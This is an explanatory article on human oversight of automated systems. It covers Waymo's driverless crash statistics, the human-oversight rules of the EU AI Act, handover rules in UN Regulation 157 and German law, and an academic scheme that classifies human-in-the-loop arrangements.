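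An outside study by the insurer-funded IIHS also found fewer crashes, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Researchers used crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS announcement, found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars. This is evidence against the worry that driverless cars brake unexpectedly and cause other drivers to hit them.

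The size of the improvement depends on which crashes count. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable ones. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for reporting crashes to the police may explain the smaller reduction. The two comparisons also cover different periods.

Streetsblog USA considers the average human driver far too low a standard, since that average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. An insurance comparison summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) partly addresses this problem. Over 25.3 million miles, injury claims against Waymo were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Old cars therefore explain little of the gap,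 but the comparison does not separate sober drivers from drunk ones.

Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, where its cars kept entering closed lanes. It also covers too few miles to compare deaths. In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, the engineer Steven Shladover calculates that American drivers have about one fatal crash in every 3.6 million hours of driving. At 30 mph that is 108 million miles, so human drivers would have had only two or three fatal crashes over the distance Waymo's cars drove.

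The results do not cover other companies, which do not publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every US operator by comparing the mix of crash types rather than crash rates, but a company could have an ordinary mix and still crash twice as often.

These figures are strong evidence that a car can be safer than an average driver without a person ready to take over within seconds. But the cars had remote assistance throughout the comparison, which Waymo calls part of the reason it has been able to expand safely, so the figures don't show that the cars need no people. Testing what the remote staff contribute would require comparing these cars with similar ones that stop and wait when they are unsure.

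The figures also don't show whether a supervisor in the driver's seat would make the cars even safer. A supervisor was on board in 25 of the 89 police-reportable Waymo crashes that IIHS identified, but IIHS gives no mileage for those trips. Crash rates leave out other harms, such as the 40-minute delay to an ambulance during San Francisco's power cut.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires a human fallback for "high-risk" AI systems, including those that assess job applicants or borrowers. Under Article 14, the company that supplies the system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely, for instance with a stop button.

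For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. If each independently misses 10% of false matches, together they miss 1%. The benefit shrinks if both trust the same on-screen score.

Article 14 also says that overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since someone who knows about the bias can still accept a plausible wrong answer at the end of a long shift. The organisation using the system usually controls how long shifts are. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the law divides responsibility for automation bias between these organisations and the systems' providers.

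The European Commission's *Article 15* covers machine fallbacks. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as optional ways to achieve this.

Neither article applies to these systems yet. According to the National Law Review, a 2026 amendment moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late preparation of technical standards and national authorities.

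Cars are largely outside these rules even after those dates, because they have their own approval law. *Article 109* only requires the European Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain vehicle rules. Drivers therefore have to look outside the AI Act to find out what a car must do in a handover.

UN Regulation No 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 cars that keep their lane on motorways and similar roads. When such a car signals the driver to take control, it must keep driving while it waits for a response. If the driver does not respond, the car must begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre. It must normally wait at least 10 seconds before doing so, during which a car at 110 km/h covers about 306 metres, but it may begin at once after a severe fault. The regulation gives the driver the first chance to respond and uses the machine as a backup. The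 global rules adopted in June 2026 also cover cars without a driver.

Germany's Road Traffic Act deals with liability after such a request. It lets a driver look away while an approved system is driving but requires them to take over "without undue delay" when the system issues a takeover request. The driver must also take over without a request if the system obviously can no longer work as intended, for instance because a tyre has burst.

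If a crash follows, the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable to the victim whether or not anyone was at fault, and compulsory insurance covers this. The driver is also liable unless they can show they were not at fault. The car must record when it issued a handover request and when control changed, so a driver who crashed two seconds after the request has evidence there was no time to react. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

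The law does not define undue delay in seconds, so a court has to decide from the circumstances. A driver's eight-second response might be reasonable for one request and too slow for another.

### How one legal phrase covers different arrangements

The AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, but it does not specify how much they must be able to change. Chiodo and colleagues try to make this requirement precise using oracle machines, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, query an outside source and continue with the answer. In their analysis, the person is the outside source, and a query counts as real only if the answer can change the result in some way other than stopping the program.

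They distinguish three arrangements, which they illustrate with a route planner:

| Arrangement | Real questions | The driver's part in planning a route | A likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trivial monitoring** | None | Accepts or rejects one route | The driver approves out of habit |
| **Endpoint action** | One, at the end | Chooses from several finished routes | The list leaves out something important |
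| **Involved interaction** | Several, along the way | Answers questions about time, tolls and stops as the planner works | The driver gets tired, or nobody can trace which answer caused the problem |

All three have a "human in the loop", and a company could describe any of them as human oversight. Chiodo and colleagues argue that trivial monitoring cannot meet the standard of "effective" in the AI Act or "meaningful" in official guidance on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. But they find that neither law specifies which arrangement would meet it.

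Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied it to SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied a score and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that the score itself could count as an automated decision if a bank relied on it heavily when deciding whether to lend.

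On paper, the bank had an endpoint action, since an employee could weigh the score against other information before deciding. But an employee who accepts everyone above a certain score and refuses everyone below it is doing what a one-line program could do. Chiodo and colleagues say the arrangement had slipped back into trivial monitoring, although no procedure or job title had to change.

Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible, partly because the person learns something from each question about how the system is reaching its result. This suits a loan application, which can wait an afternoon, but not a car about to leave its lane. Asking more questions does not guarantee that the person will catch more errors, and Chiodo and colleagues offer no experiment that measures this.

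Their scheme also puts the Uber operator in the same category as someone who can only press a stop button, because neither can change the software's decisions. Yet the operator could steer around a pedestrian after switching the software off. For a safety regulator, what the person can do after stopping the software matters as much as how many queries the software sent them beforehand.

Closer cooperation also makes legal responsibility harder to assign. If an employee answers 20 questions and the system then refuses a loan unfairly, it may be impossible to tell which answer, if any, caused the refusal. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts borrow from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Some victims had worked for several employers and could not prove whose asbestos had made them ill, so the courts held each employer liable for materially increasing the risk.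 In the same way, a court could make a company pay part of the damages if it gave its supervisors too little training or too little time to react.
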